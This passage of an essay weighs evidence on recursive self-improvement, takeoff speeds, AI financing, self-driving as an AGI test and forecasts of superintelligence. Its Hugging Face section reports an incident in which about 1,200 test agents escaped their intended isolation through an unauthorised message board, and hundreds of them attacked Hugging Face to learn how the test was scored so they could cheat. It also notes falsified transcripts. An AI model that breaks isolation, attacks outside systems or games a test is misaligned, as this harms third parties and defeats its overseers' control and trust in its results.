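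Results are worse on another test, TASTE, Anthropic's benchmark for judgement in AI safety research. Zvi, a blogger who publishes weekly summaries of AI news, wrote about it in November 2026. Once testers remove a shortcut that lets models guess the answers, newer models score lower than older ones, and some OpenAI models score below chance. This may mean that those models' standards for good research differ from those of the people who wrote the test. Neither test is good enough to show whether models are closing the gap.

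*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether the whole self-improvement loop is strong enough to sustain itself. It starts with algorithmic efficiency, or how little computing power developers need to train a model to a given standard. By one measure, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year.

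Better algorithms affect the search for further improvements in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they make AI more capable, which helps with finding it. Cunningham and colleagues measure each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if

*s* + *ac* > 1

where *s* is the direct effect of better algorithms on the rate of new improvements, *a* is their effect on AI's capabilities, and *c* is the effect of those capabilities on the rate of new improvements. The threshold is 1 because, if algorithms that are twice as good lead to improvements that come twice as fast, the percentage growth rate stays the same. It rises only if improvements come more than twice as fast.

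For example, if *s* is 0.4, *a* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.8, the sum is 0.8 and growth gradually slows. If AI becomes more useful in research and *c* rises to 1.4, the sum is 1.1 and growth speeds up. These numbers are invented, but a loop can cross the threshold in this way because AI takes over more of the research, without any change in how the algorithms work. Below the threshold, progress in this model can continue indefinitely at a falling percentage rate, whereas the formula with a constant *r* below 1 puts a ceiling on the total gain.

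Cunningham and colleagues then compare the threshold with data from the AI companies. They measure capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. By their calculation, acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Estimates based on AI engineers' reports suggest that the real figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. Compounded over ten points, a 9% gain per point would make research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with about four times at 15%.

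The 9% could be too high, because it depends on engineers' own reports, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. But Cunningham and colleagues find ample evidence that the figure has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their threshold is also demanding because it assumes that human labour and computing power stay fixed, so AI could make research much faster without reaching it.

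The technologist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's time horizons with data on what agents do inside OpenAI and Google. METR's tasks have answers that software can mark, so they leave out much of the mess of real work. Naam finds that agents manage far shorter tasks in real research. From June to October 2026, the length of task that agents could handle inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict.

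Four months is a short period, and researchers may give agents messier jobs as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Naam's data also come from the companies themselves, and he notes that Anthropic hasn't released anything as detailed. Still, his comparison covers the work that matters for research automation. A model that can complete a neat 16-hour task may still need help with a four-hour task in a real laboratory, and OpenAI's figure for interventions suggests this is common.

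There are signs of faster progress since September. Woodhouse, in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, reports that Anthropic has acknowledged its pace could now be twice what it was in 2024–2025, and concludes that Anthropic has largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement. This is weaker evidence than the system card because Woodhouse is a commentator paraphrasing the company. A doubled pace could also come partly from more staff and chips. And it would not by itself meet the definition Anthropic gave in June, which requires a system to design and develop its own successor fully autonomously.

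It would be better to measure the resulting models than the work that went into them. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that in late November OpenAI published figures on how the perplexity of its models had improved over time, and proposed using them to track the pace of progress. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of eight means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Perplexity can improve through more computing power as well as better research, so one would need figures on both to tell how much the agents had contributed.

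A company that wants investors has reason to exaggerate how quickly its technology is advancing, but evidence of acceleration also attracts regulators, which gives it a reason not to exaggerate. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, around the same time as the company released its figures, OpenAI's chief scientist published a warning that called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to impose safety rules.

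### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills and meant each agent to work in isolation. A large group of them found a way to exchange messages and began to work together, and many went on to attack Hugging Face.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three investigators from METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research learned during six days at OpenAI. From 7 to 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 took part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, describes the agents' work as several days of coordinated research and development aimed at cheating to get a good result on the test.

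This incident is probably the closest that AI agents have been observed to come to spontaneous organisation. No engineer assigned them roles or built their message board. The board could also have served as a shared store that lets successful methods spread through a network nobody trains. The agents averaged nearly 60 messages and files each and kept up a joint effort for days. Most controlled experiments on groups of agents have used fewer than ten members, so the incident shows that agents can coordinate on a much larger scale, at least for a while.

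A large group can succeed at something its members usually fail at just by making more attempts, so such a success doesn't show that the group was more generally intelligent than its members. Suppose one agent has a 0.2% chance of making a particular discovery. If 1,200 agents try independently, there is about a 91% chance that at least one will succeed, and it can then tell all the others in a single message. The group does far better than a typical member, even though one agent made the discovery.

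The group also had a lot of computing power. If all 1,200 agents had run continuously for the week, they would have done as much work as one agent running for 23 years. Nobody gave a single agent that much time, or asked 1,200 agents to work without communicating, so we can't tell how much the message board added. It probably helped, since the agents could build on one another's findings.

The agents also didn't need a collective mind to share a goal. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that, according to METR's reconstruction, the motive for the attack was to learn how the test's scoring program worked. OpenAI had given all the agents the same kind of test, so they had similar reasons to want that information.

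A patchwork AGI would have to solve problems in many areas that its members couldn't solve alone. These agents worked on software and hacking, which the underlying models had already learned to do. The evidence would be much better if the same group had also designed a bridge and settled a legal dispute when no member could do either. Also, according to noze, 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained false information that made them unreliable as a record of what the agents did.

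### How cloud services pay for larger models

Cloud companies also contribute to AI by renting computing power to laboratories that would otherwise need to build their own data centres to train large models. Google Cloud (2026) announced in April that it would supply more computing power to Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, for research and for training frontier models. In early tests, the new machines trained and ran models twice as fast as the previous generation, though this figure comes from a press release.

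OpenAI's growth depended on a similar arrangement. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company in 2019, and OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft already had a large business running other companies' software, which gave it the money and experience to build data centres for AI. Amazon later invested billions in Anthropic, which trains models on Amazon's cloud.

Revenue from the models can then help pay for further training. Suppose a company spends $5 billion on training a model and earns $15 billion from selling access to it. If running the model and paying staff cost $8 billion, the remaining $7 billion would pay for a training run 40% larger than the last. If they cost $12 billion, the remaining $3 billion would pay for a smaller run, and the company would need investors to keep growing. The same arithmetic applies to the feedback loop, with research gains in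 place of money.

Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in their fuller model. More useful AI raises economic output, some of which pays for more chips and data, and these produce better AI. The loop can therefore relieve a shortage of computing power that would otherwise hold research back. It works even if AI never does any research, because customers' payments can buy chips for human researchers.

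Investors can pay for larger models before the revenue arrives. Anthropic, for example, first sold shares on the stock market in November 2026. Companies need this capital because a leading model costs several billion dollars, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). It counts only five companies that have been able to spend that much. Three of them, including Meta, have had disappointing results, so money on this scale seems necessary for a leading model but not sufficient.

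Second Thoughts also estimates that the world's supply of AI computing power grew by a factor of 1,000 from the beginning of 2022 to the second quarter of 2026. This doesn't fit well with the estimate that the supply has doubled every seven months, which implies growth by a factor of about 200 over that period. The two estimates may cover different chips. Either figure is far higher than cloud companies could have achieved without expecting to make a lot of money from AI.

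Before ChatGPT, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games, and developers could use similar chips to train language models. Video games may well have brought AI forward by years in this way, although the games themselves were not turning into a superintelligence. Cloud services are more closely connected to AI development, because the same company often trains a model, sells it and uses the income to train the next one. If customers stopped paying for AI services, the next models would probably be smaller or arrive later.

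The growth in spending can't continue at this rate for long. If computing power kept doubling every seven months for another four years, the stock would be about 116 times as large as it is today. Even if the price of computing halved every two years, companies would have to spend about 29 times as much to build and maintain it. They would also need enough electricity, which Cunningham and colleagues name as a possible limit, along with capital and the growth of the wider economy. Income from AI services would have to grow nearly as fast as the spending, or investors would have to keep believing that it eventually will.

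## Evidence from past products and from forecasts

Like video games, machine translation helped AI without anyone planning it. Research on it supplied the design behind today's language models. Many people saw IBM's Deep Blue and Watson as steps towards general intelligence, but they led to much less. Such histories show what happens to products over decades, which no experiment can. However, there are few of them, and people usually choose them after they know the outcome.

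### What earlier products contributed

Before 2017, most translation networks processed sentences one word at a time, which left much of a chip's capacity unused. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017), by Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced a network called the Transformer, which processes all the words at once. For each word, it calculates how relevant every other word is and combines information from the relevant ones. The researchers trained their best version for three and a half days on eight graphics chips, and it beat earlier systems at translating English into German.

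OpenAI soon trained Transformers to predict text instead of translating it, which led to GPT-2 and its successors. The translation network never became general, and more pairs of English and German sentences would only have made it a better translator. Other people produced general models by training the same design on a much broader task. None of the five routes quite covers this, though resource supply comes closest if ideas count as a resource alongside data, chips and money.

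It is unclear how much difference the Transformer made. Researchers had used attention in translation since 2014, and others were already training language models with older designs. The Transformer probably saved the field some time, but no one can test how the field would have progressed without it.

Graphics chips are a clearer example of a product supplying resources for AI. To draw a game, a chip does the same simple arithmetic for millions of pixels at once, and a neural network needs similar calculations. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that let programmers use its chips for other work. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto trained an image-recognition network called AlexNet on two gaming cards in about six days. Its five guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of the test pictures, compared with 26.2% for the next-best entry in that year's contest.

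Deep Blue contributed much less. Its builders designed chips specifically for chess, and together these chips examined about 200 million positions a second. IBM retired the machine after it beat Kasparov.

Watson is more informative because IBM tried hard to make it useful elsewhere. In 2011 it beat two champions at *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show. It used more than 100 techniques, some to search a large store of text for possible answers and others to score the evidence for each, and a final step weighed the scores. This was the combination route on a small scale, since none of the techniques could have played the game alone. IBM then sold Watson as an adviser to doctors. A cancer centre in Texas spent $62 million on one project and shelved it, and in 2022 IBM sold much of its Watson health business. *Jeopardy!* questions cover almost every subject, but nearly all of them ask for a short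 answer that is already written down somewhere, whereas a patient's records don't contain ready-made answers to a doctor's questions.

Chip-design software is a precedent for research automation. Engineers have used programs to lay out and check circuits since the 1980s, and those programs run on computers containing earlier chips. This feedback loop has helped produce every new generation of chips since then, and no team could place billions of transistors by hand. Yet the programs still only design chips, so a product can be an essential part of a feedback loop without becoming more general.

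| Product | Main contribution to AI | Route it illustrates | Did the product become general? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation research | The Transformer | Closest to resource supply | No |
| Graphics chips for games | Cheap parallel computing | Resource supply | No |
| Deep Blue | Little beyond chess | None | No |
| Watson | A designed team of techniques | Combination, for quiz questions | No |
| Chip-design software | Better chips, sooner | Research automation | No |
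| Text predictors such as GPT-2 | Broad ability from one objective | Generalisation | Its successors became broad |

Spontaneous emergence has no row because no product offers a convincing example of it.

Anyone who traces the causes of today's language models will find the Transformer and the gaming chip. Predicting which products will matter is much harder. Suppose companies released 1,000 computing products in some decade and two of them later proved important to AI. A historian would find both, but an investor at the time who picked one product at random would have had a 0.2% chance of being right. In 2011, Watson would have seemed a better bet than research on translation, which later led to the Transformer.

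Sceptics also choose their examples selectively. Deep Blue and Watson are often cited as examples of the first-step fallacy partly because IBM made them famous. A fairer study would list products before anyone knew how they would turn out and follow all of them. It would probably find that most contributed nothing to general AI, a few contributed parts or money, and very few became general themselves.

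### The dispute over gradual progress

Hindsight also complicates a long debate about whether AI will advance in small steps or in one large one. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* begins with a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about superintelligent AI. Hanson expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, in which each invention made others possible and industrialisation didn't happen at any single moment. Yudkowsky expected AI to go from roughly human intelligence to far beyond it in anywhere from a few hours to a few years. Hanson also thought the first human-like AIs would be copies of human brains, which looks less likely now that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying.

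In *Takeoff speeds*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argued for gradual progress. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first, and that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would already transform the world. He proposed testing this view by whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

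World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing 2.8% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Christiano was therefore predicting an intermediate stage in which life would still feel extremely fast.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky grants that precursors always exist but denies that they have a proportionate effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost did. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but these were not aircraft that flew 80% slower. He argues that after any sudden breakthrough, people will be able to look back and name earlier systems that foreshadowed it, but that this will not have helped them beforehand.

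The reactor is a good example because the formula for a feedback loop explains it. Raising *r*, the size of each round's gain as a fraction of the one before, from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the total ten times as large, and at 1 the total has no limit. So engineers can raise *r* smoothly and still see an abrupt change in the result. Christiano answers that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. The reactor also goes through a mediocre stage, so the disagreement is about how long that stage lasts for AI and how much happens during it.

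Yudkowsky's other main example is evolution. He says chimpanzees have nearly all the biological machinery of the human brain but far less than 10% of our effect on the world. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology or science, so a small change could greatly improve abilities that had not yet been optimised. AI companies do optimise for usefulness, he argues, and they will notice any easy change that makes a product much better. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that forgot to set up a sales department. Its sales would jump once it set one up, but few companies make that mistake.

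In his reply, Christiano predicts smooth progress in whatever engineers optimise but allows for sudden changes in everything else. Carmakers optimise driving, so gradual improvement in driving tells us little about how a car's unrelated abilities would change, if it had any. On his view, general-purpose models should become general gradually, because their developers are trying to make them general. A driving model's general ability could jump, but because carmakers don't optimise it, it is more likely to stay near zero.

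Each side can find historical comparisons that suit it, which Astral Codex Ten calls "reference class tennis". Yudkowsky favors nuclear weapons, Bitcoin and AlphaGo, while Christiano prefers ships, computers and chess programs. Even one case can be hard to classify. In a later discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano suggests that Yudkowsky overestimates the size of AlphaGo's jump, and asks how it would compare with the long record of improvement in chess engines.

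The research group AI Impacts tried to count sudden jumps in technological progress instead of relying on chosen examples. Its *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) looked at nearly 40 measures of technology, such as the size of ships and the power of explosives. For each measure, the researchers extended the earlier trend and calculated how many years ahead of it a new record was. If the record length for ships had been growing by a metre a year and a new ship beat the trend by 15 metres, that would be a 15-year discontinuity.

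The researchers found ten events that clearly jumped more than 100 years ahead on at least one measure, including the first nuclear weapons, and 53 others that were smaller or less certain. Large jumps do happen, but the count overstates how common they are across technology because the researchers looked for measures that were likely to contain them. By contrast, the best chess programs showed no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018.

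A jump on one measure doesn't make a product general either. Nuclear weapons were an enormous advance in explosives and did nothing except explode.

Both sides could cite a recent case from mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis is that a certain function's important zeros all lie on one line. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that rules out zeros in only part of the region where they might be. Alpöge announced his proof of the full hypothesis six weeks later. A slightly worse version came first, as Christiano would expect. But Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that he had never expected to see even the weaker result in his lifetime, and that the full proof was far more shocking. Six weeks was also very little time to use the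 first result as a warning.

Gradual progress need not be slow. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. In the researcher Tom Davidson's model, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports Christiano as saying that the most obvious way he has been wrong is that AI has moved much faster than he expected.

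### A rising average and a single product

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is probably the best long-term record of overall AI capabilities. These are its scores for four leading models, with the average rate of improvement between them.

| Model | Released | Score | Points a year since the previous model in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
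| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

The rates depend a good deal on which models one picks. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. A later fit by Epoch gives a fairly steady 14 points a year since September 2024. So the pace changed, but there was no sudden leap like the one nuclear weapons made. But an index that combines many tests tends to look smooth even when results on single tests jump.

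Even smooth progress in AI would not mean that any one product keeps improving. The index records the best model at each date, and the best model changes. If four products in a row each improve by 10 points over two years and then stall, and each new product starts where the last one stopped, the best score rises by 40 points in eight years, although no product gained more than 10. The top speed of travel rose in a similar way, as trains overtook horses and aircraft overtook trains.

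A product line has a better chance than a single product, because a company can replace everything inside it and keep the name. The Claude and GPT lines have both stayed near the top in this way, and Zvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were level on the index in mid-November 2026. If the trend leads to superintelligence, general-purpose models sold through the cloud are the obvious candidates. A driving model can't take the tests that make up the index, so the 41-point rise since GPT-4 is not evidence about whether cars are becoming general.

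The dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky still affects how reassuring a driving model's present limits are. If Christiano is right that capabilities grow gradually, a driving model on its way to general intelligence should first show some weak general ability. Experiments on transfer have found little beyond skills close to driving. If Yudkowsky is right, the lack of such ability so far is weaker evidence, because it might appear only shortly before strong general ability does. He would still need a reason to expect a sudden jump in a driving model in particular.

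### Late cars and late AGI

Some researchers use driving as a benchmark for general intelligence, whether or not cars could ever acquire it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the best-known argument of this kind in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, published in May 2019. He reasoned that an AI with human-level general intelligence should be able to drive at least as well as a person. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, had said that driverless cars would arrive on the roads over the next 30 to 50 years. Brooks concluded that AGI must be at least that far off, and probably further, because he considered driving a very low bar.

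Brooks does not claim that cars need AGI. When a reader suggested it, he said he wasn't sure even about Level 5. His argument requires only that whatever counts as AGI can also drive. In symbols, if *T*<sub>D</sub> is the date of full self-driving and *T*<sub>A</sub> the date of AGI, then

*T*<sub>A</sub> ≥ *T*<sub>D</sub>

This argument is valid if the definition of AGI includes driving, but it doesn't show which estimate to change. Someone with good evidence that AGI will arrive in 2030 could use the same inequality to conclude that full self-driving will arrive by 2030 and that Urmson was too pessimistic. Urmson was presumably assuming that engineers would not have the help of an AGI.

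One reader also objected that Urmson had been describing how long driverless cars would take to spread. In other interviews, Urmson had predicted small deployments within five years, followed by decades of expansion. Brooks replied that the early services would run in limited areas and would not be Level 5. Both were largely right, since driverless taxis now carry passengers in many American cities but no car has yet reached Level 5.

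A technology may also work long before people can buy it. Yudkowsky expects technology on the way to AGI to be good enough to build self-driving cars, but he thinks regulators could keep them off the roads. He has said, apparently seriously, that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy one. On that view, the late arrival of self-driving cars is not evidence that AGI will also arrive late. But regulation explains only part of the delay. In California, where Waymo's cars have permission to drive, staff still help cars that have stopped, which shows that the technology itself has limits.

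Brooks was right to distrust Musk's forecasts about self-driving cars, which Brooks quotes from an article by Victor Luckerson. In 2015 Musk said Teslas would have complete autonomy by 2017. In 2016 he said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017, and in 2017 he said people would be able to sleep in their cars in about two years. In 2019 he promised that the following year there would be a million cars that nobody needed to watch. Brooks predicted that no Tesla taxis would be carrying the public without a safety driver at the end of 2020, and none were.

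These misses make Musk's dates poor evidence, but they don't show that he is wrong about what is possible. Tesla now runs driverless taxis, though it started more than five years late and has far fewer than a million of them. The timing in his forecast about Tesla and AGI deserves similar skepticism, and nobody knows whether the underlying plan would work at all.

In "Self-driving as a case study for AGI" (2024), Andrej Karpathy, who led the AI team for Tesla's driver-assistance system from 2017 to 2022, treats driving as a preview of how automation spreads through the economy, beginning with partial help and moving to full automation in a few places. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he recalled a flawless demonstration ride around Palo Alto in about 2014. The ride made the technology look almost finished, but commercial services took many more years. He calls the work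 in between a "march of nines", because each further nine of reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes about the same effort.

If each additional nine of reliability takes two years, a system that works 90% of the time needs eight more years to reach 99.999%. A demonstration shows only the first nine, so people who see one tend to expect the product too soon. Karpathy has put AGI about a decade away, partly because he expects the same slow work in other fields.

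His comparison is most convincing for jobs in which a rare mistake has serious consequences. It fits mathematics badly. A model that finds a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts is very useful if a computer can check them all, whereas a car that drives safely once in 1,000 trips is useless. AI research lies somewhere between the two, since a failed experiment wastes computing power but rarely hurts anyone. Much of it could therefore be automated by systems less reliable than a self-driving car needs to be.

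### The Riemann proof and the missing Level 5 car

Musk declared on 22 November 2026 that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. El Cronista (2026) notes that he was reacting to Alpöge's proof, and that his post neither gave specific evidence nor named the model he meant. LeCun replied that AI still lacked Level 5 driving, "a task that most 17 year olds can learn in 20 hours of practice" (NDTV, 2026). He added that companies have billions of hours of training data, and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

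The proof has held up. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how two organisations in the Lean community certified it the next day. Two tools confirmed that the code states the Riemann hypothesis correctly, and separate checkers then confirmed the proof. An error would now require faults in several programs at once. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that versions of Lean's core are written in several programming languages and are unlikely to share a bug.

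Formal acceptance will take longer. At the start of December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge its $1 million prize. The prize rules, which predate this kind of AI, require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. No human fully understands the proof yet. Alessandro Maria Masullo's rival proof, about 900 pages long and written without AI, is still under review.

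Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gives the best argument for treating the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a sign of superintelligence. As Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* summarises it, the hypothesis was harder than the problems in nearly every other field, so AI now has enough raw intelligence for all of them and lacks only context and know-how. This argument treats difficulty as a single scale, which the history of AI gives us reason to doubt. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* suggests the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, and the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. Alpöge also chose the approach to the proof, though by his own account Claude often outpaced him.

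LeCun's point about how efficiently people learn is weaker if childhood counts as training, but it still holds. One of the objections that NDTV collected is that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training before the first driving lesson, or about 93,000 hours at 15 waking hours a day. Tesla's customers have driven over 10 billion miles with its software, or roughly 330 million hours at 30 miles an hour. Counting childhood narrows the gap a great deal, but the fleet still has more than 3,000 times as much experience.

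Another user said that self-driving cars are already superhuman. They may be, if that means having fewer crashes per mile where they operate, but that doesn't make them Level 5.

LeCun has used this argument before. In April 2024, when Musk was predicting that AI could be smarter than people by 2026, LeCun told reporters that a system smarter than humans could learn to drive in under a day, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI boss slams Elon Musk*. But in 2022 he had told ZDNet (*Meta's AI guru LeCun*) that Level 5 cars without common sense were entirely possible, given an enormous amount of engineering. If he was right in 2022, driving is a poor test, because a Level 5 car would not show that AI had common sense, and the lack of one might show only that nobody had finished the engineering.

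LeCun, Musk and Wang all have a stake in the answer. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports that LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion to develop an alternative to language models. Musk and Wang work for companies that compete to build superintelligence.

The word "virtually" in Bostrom's definition leaves room for exceptions, so a system that couldn't drive could still be a superintelligence. LeCun's mention of robots strengthens his case, because physical work is a large part of what people do and can't easily count as a single exception. Some physical work depends more on hands and batteries than on intelligence, but working out how to clear an unfamiliar kitchen table is a cognitive task.

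The argument also compares different systems, since Claude helped to prove the theorem and other models drive the cars. Nobody has shown that Claude couldn't drive, although a model of that size would probably respond too slowly. We can ask whether a superintelligence would have helped engineers build a Level 5 system by now, but the answer depends on how long it has existed.

LeCun's evidence, the absence of Level 5 cars, was weak two days after the proof but would become much stronger if there were still none in 2031. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 98% chance that no Level 5 car exists a month after superintelligence arrives, and a 99% chance if it hasn't arrived. The absence of such a car is then almost no evidence either way. After five years the chances might be 20% and 70%, and the absence would count against superintelligence having arrived by a factor of 3.5.

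The missing self-driving car is not evidence against superhuman ability in mathematics. A computer has checked the proof, and the proof's correctness does not depend on whether self-driving cars work. Musk inferred ability in all domains from a success in one. LeCun is right that this doesn't follow, but a failure in another domain doesn't disprove the success.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of AGI now range from the next few years to the second half of the century, partly because forecasters are predicting different milestones. Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from the public, has one question about "weakly general" AI, which has to pass a set of written tests and play a video game. Another, on the first general AI system, also requires a robot that can assemble a model car from instructions. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel about AI that outperforms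 the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Forecast | What it dates | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system, including robotics | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
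| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence, if nobody slows down | About a one-in-three chance within a year |

Brooks's inequality applies to only some of these definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition leaves out physical jobs, so an AI could meet it without being able to drive. The robotics requirement on Metaculus may partly explain why its second date is four years later than its first.

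The institute's dates are also less certain than they look. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts give AGI roughly a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. They answered in April and May, before GPT-6 Astra and the Riemann proof, and the institute suggests that the median expert has been substantially underestimating progress.

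Christiano's figure comes from his own judgement. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, warns that there is no model or set of past cases for calculating the risk of an AI takeover, so any number is a subjective opinion. The same seems true of the arrival of superintelligence. He does describe a route, however, as he expects AI to automate AI research and make progress much faster within a year or two.

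The forecasting group AI Futures also builds research automation into its predictions. In its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI overtakes the best human programmers in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence within about a year by speeding up AI research. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that METR's time horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, if a model had a 16-hour horizon in spring 2026, its successors would complete month-long tasks by the middle of 2027 and year-long tasks by late 2028. This assumes that the trend continues and that success on METR's tidy tasks carries over to real research, which Naam disputes.

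These forecasts mostly concern timing and leave out which product, if any, superintelligence would grow from. Two surveys of researchers come closer to addressing how it would develop. In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reported that 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The question concerned general-purpose models, and the answers predate the models of 2026.

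In the other survey, conducted in 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked which research approaches would contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. The options included robotics, large datasets and faster hardware, but not cars or cloud services. Respondents could choose several. About 48% chose cognitive science, the most popular answer, and about 40% chose artificial neural networks, which every leading general-purpose model now uses.
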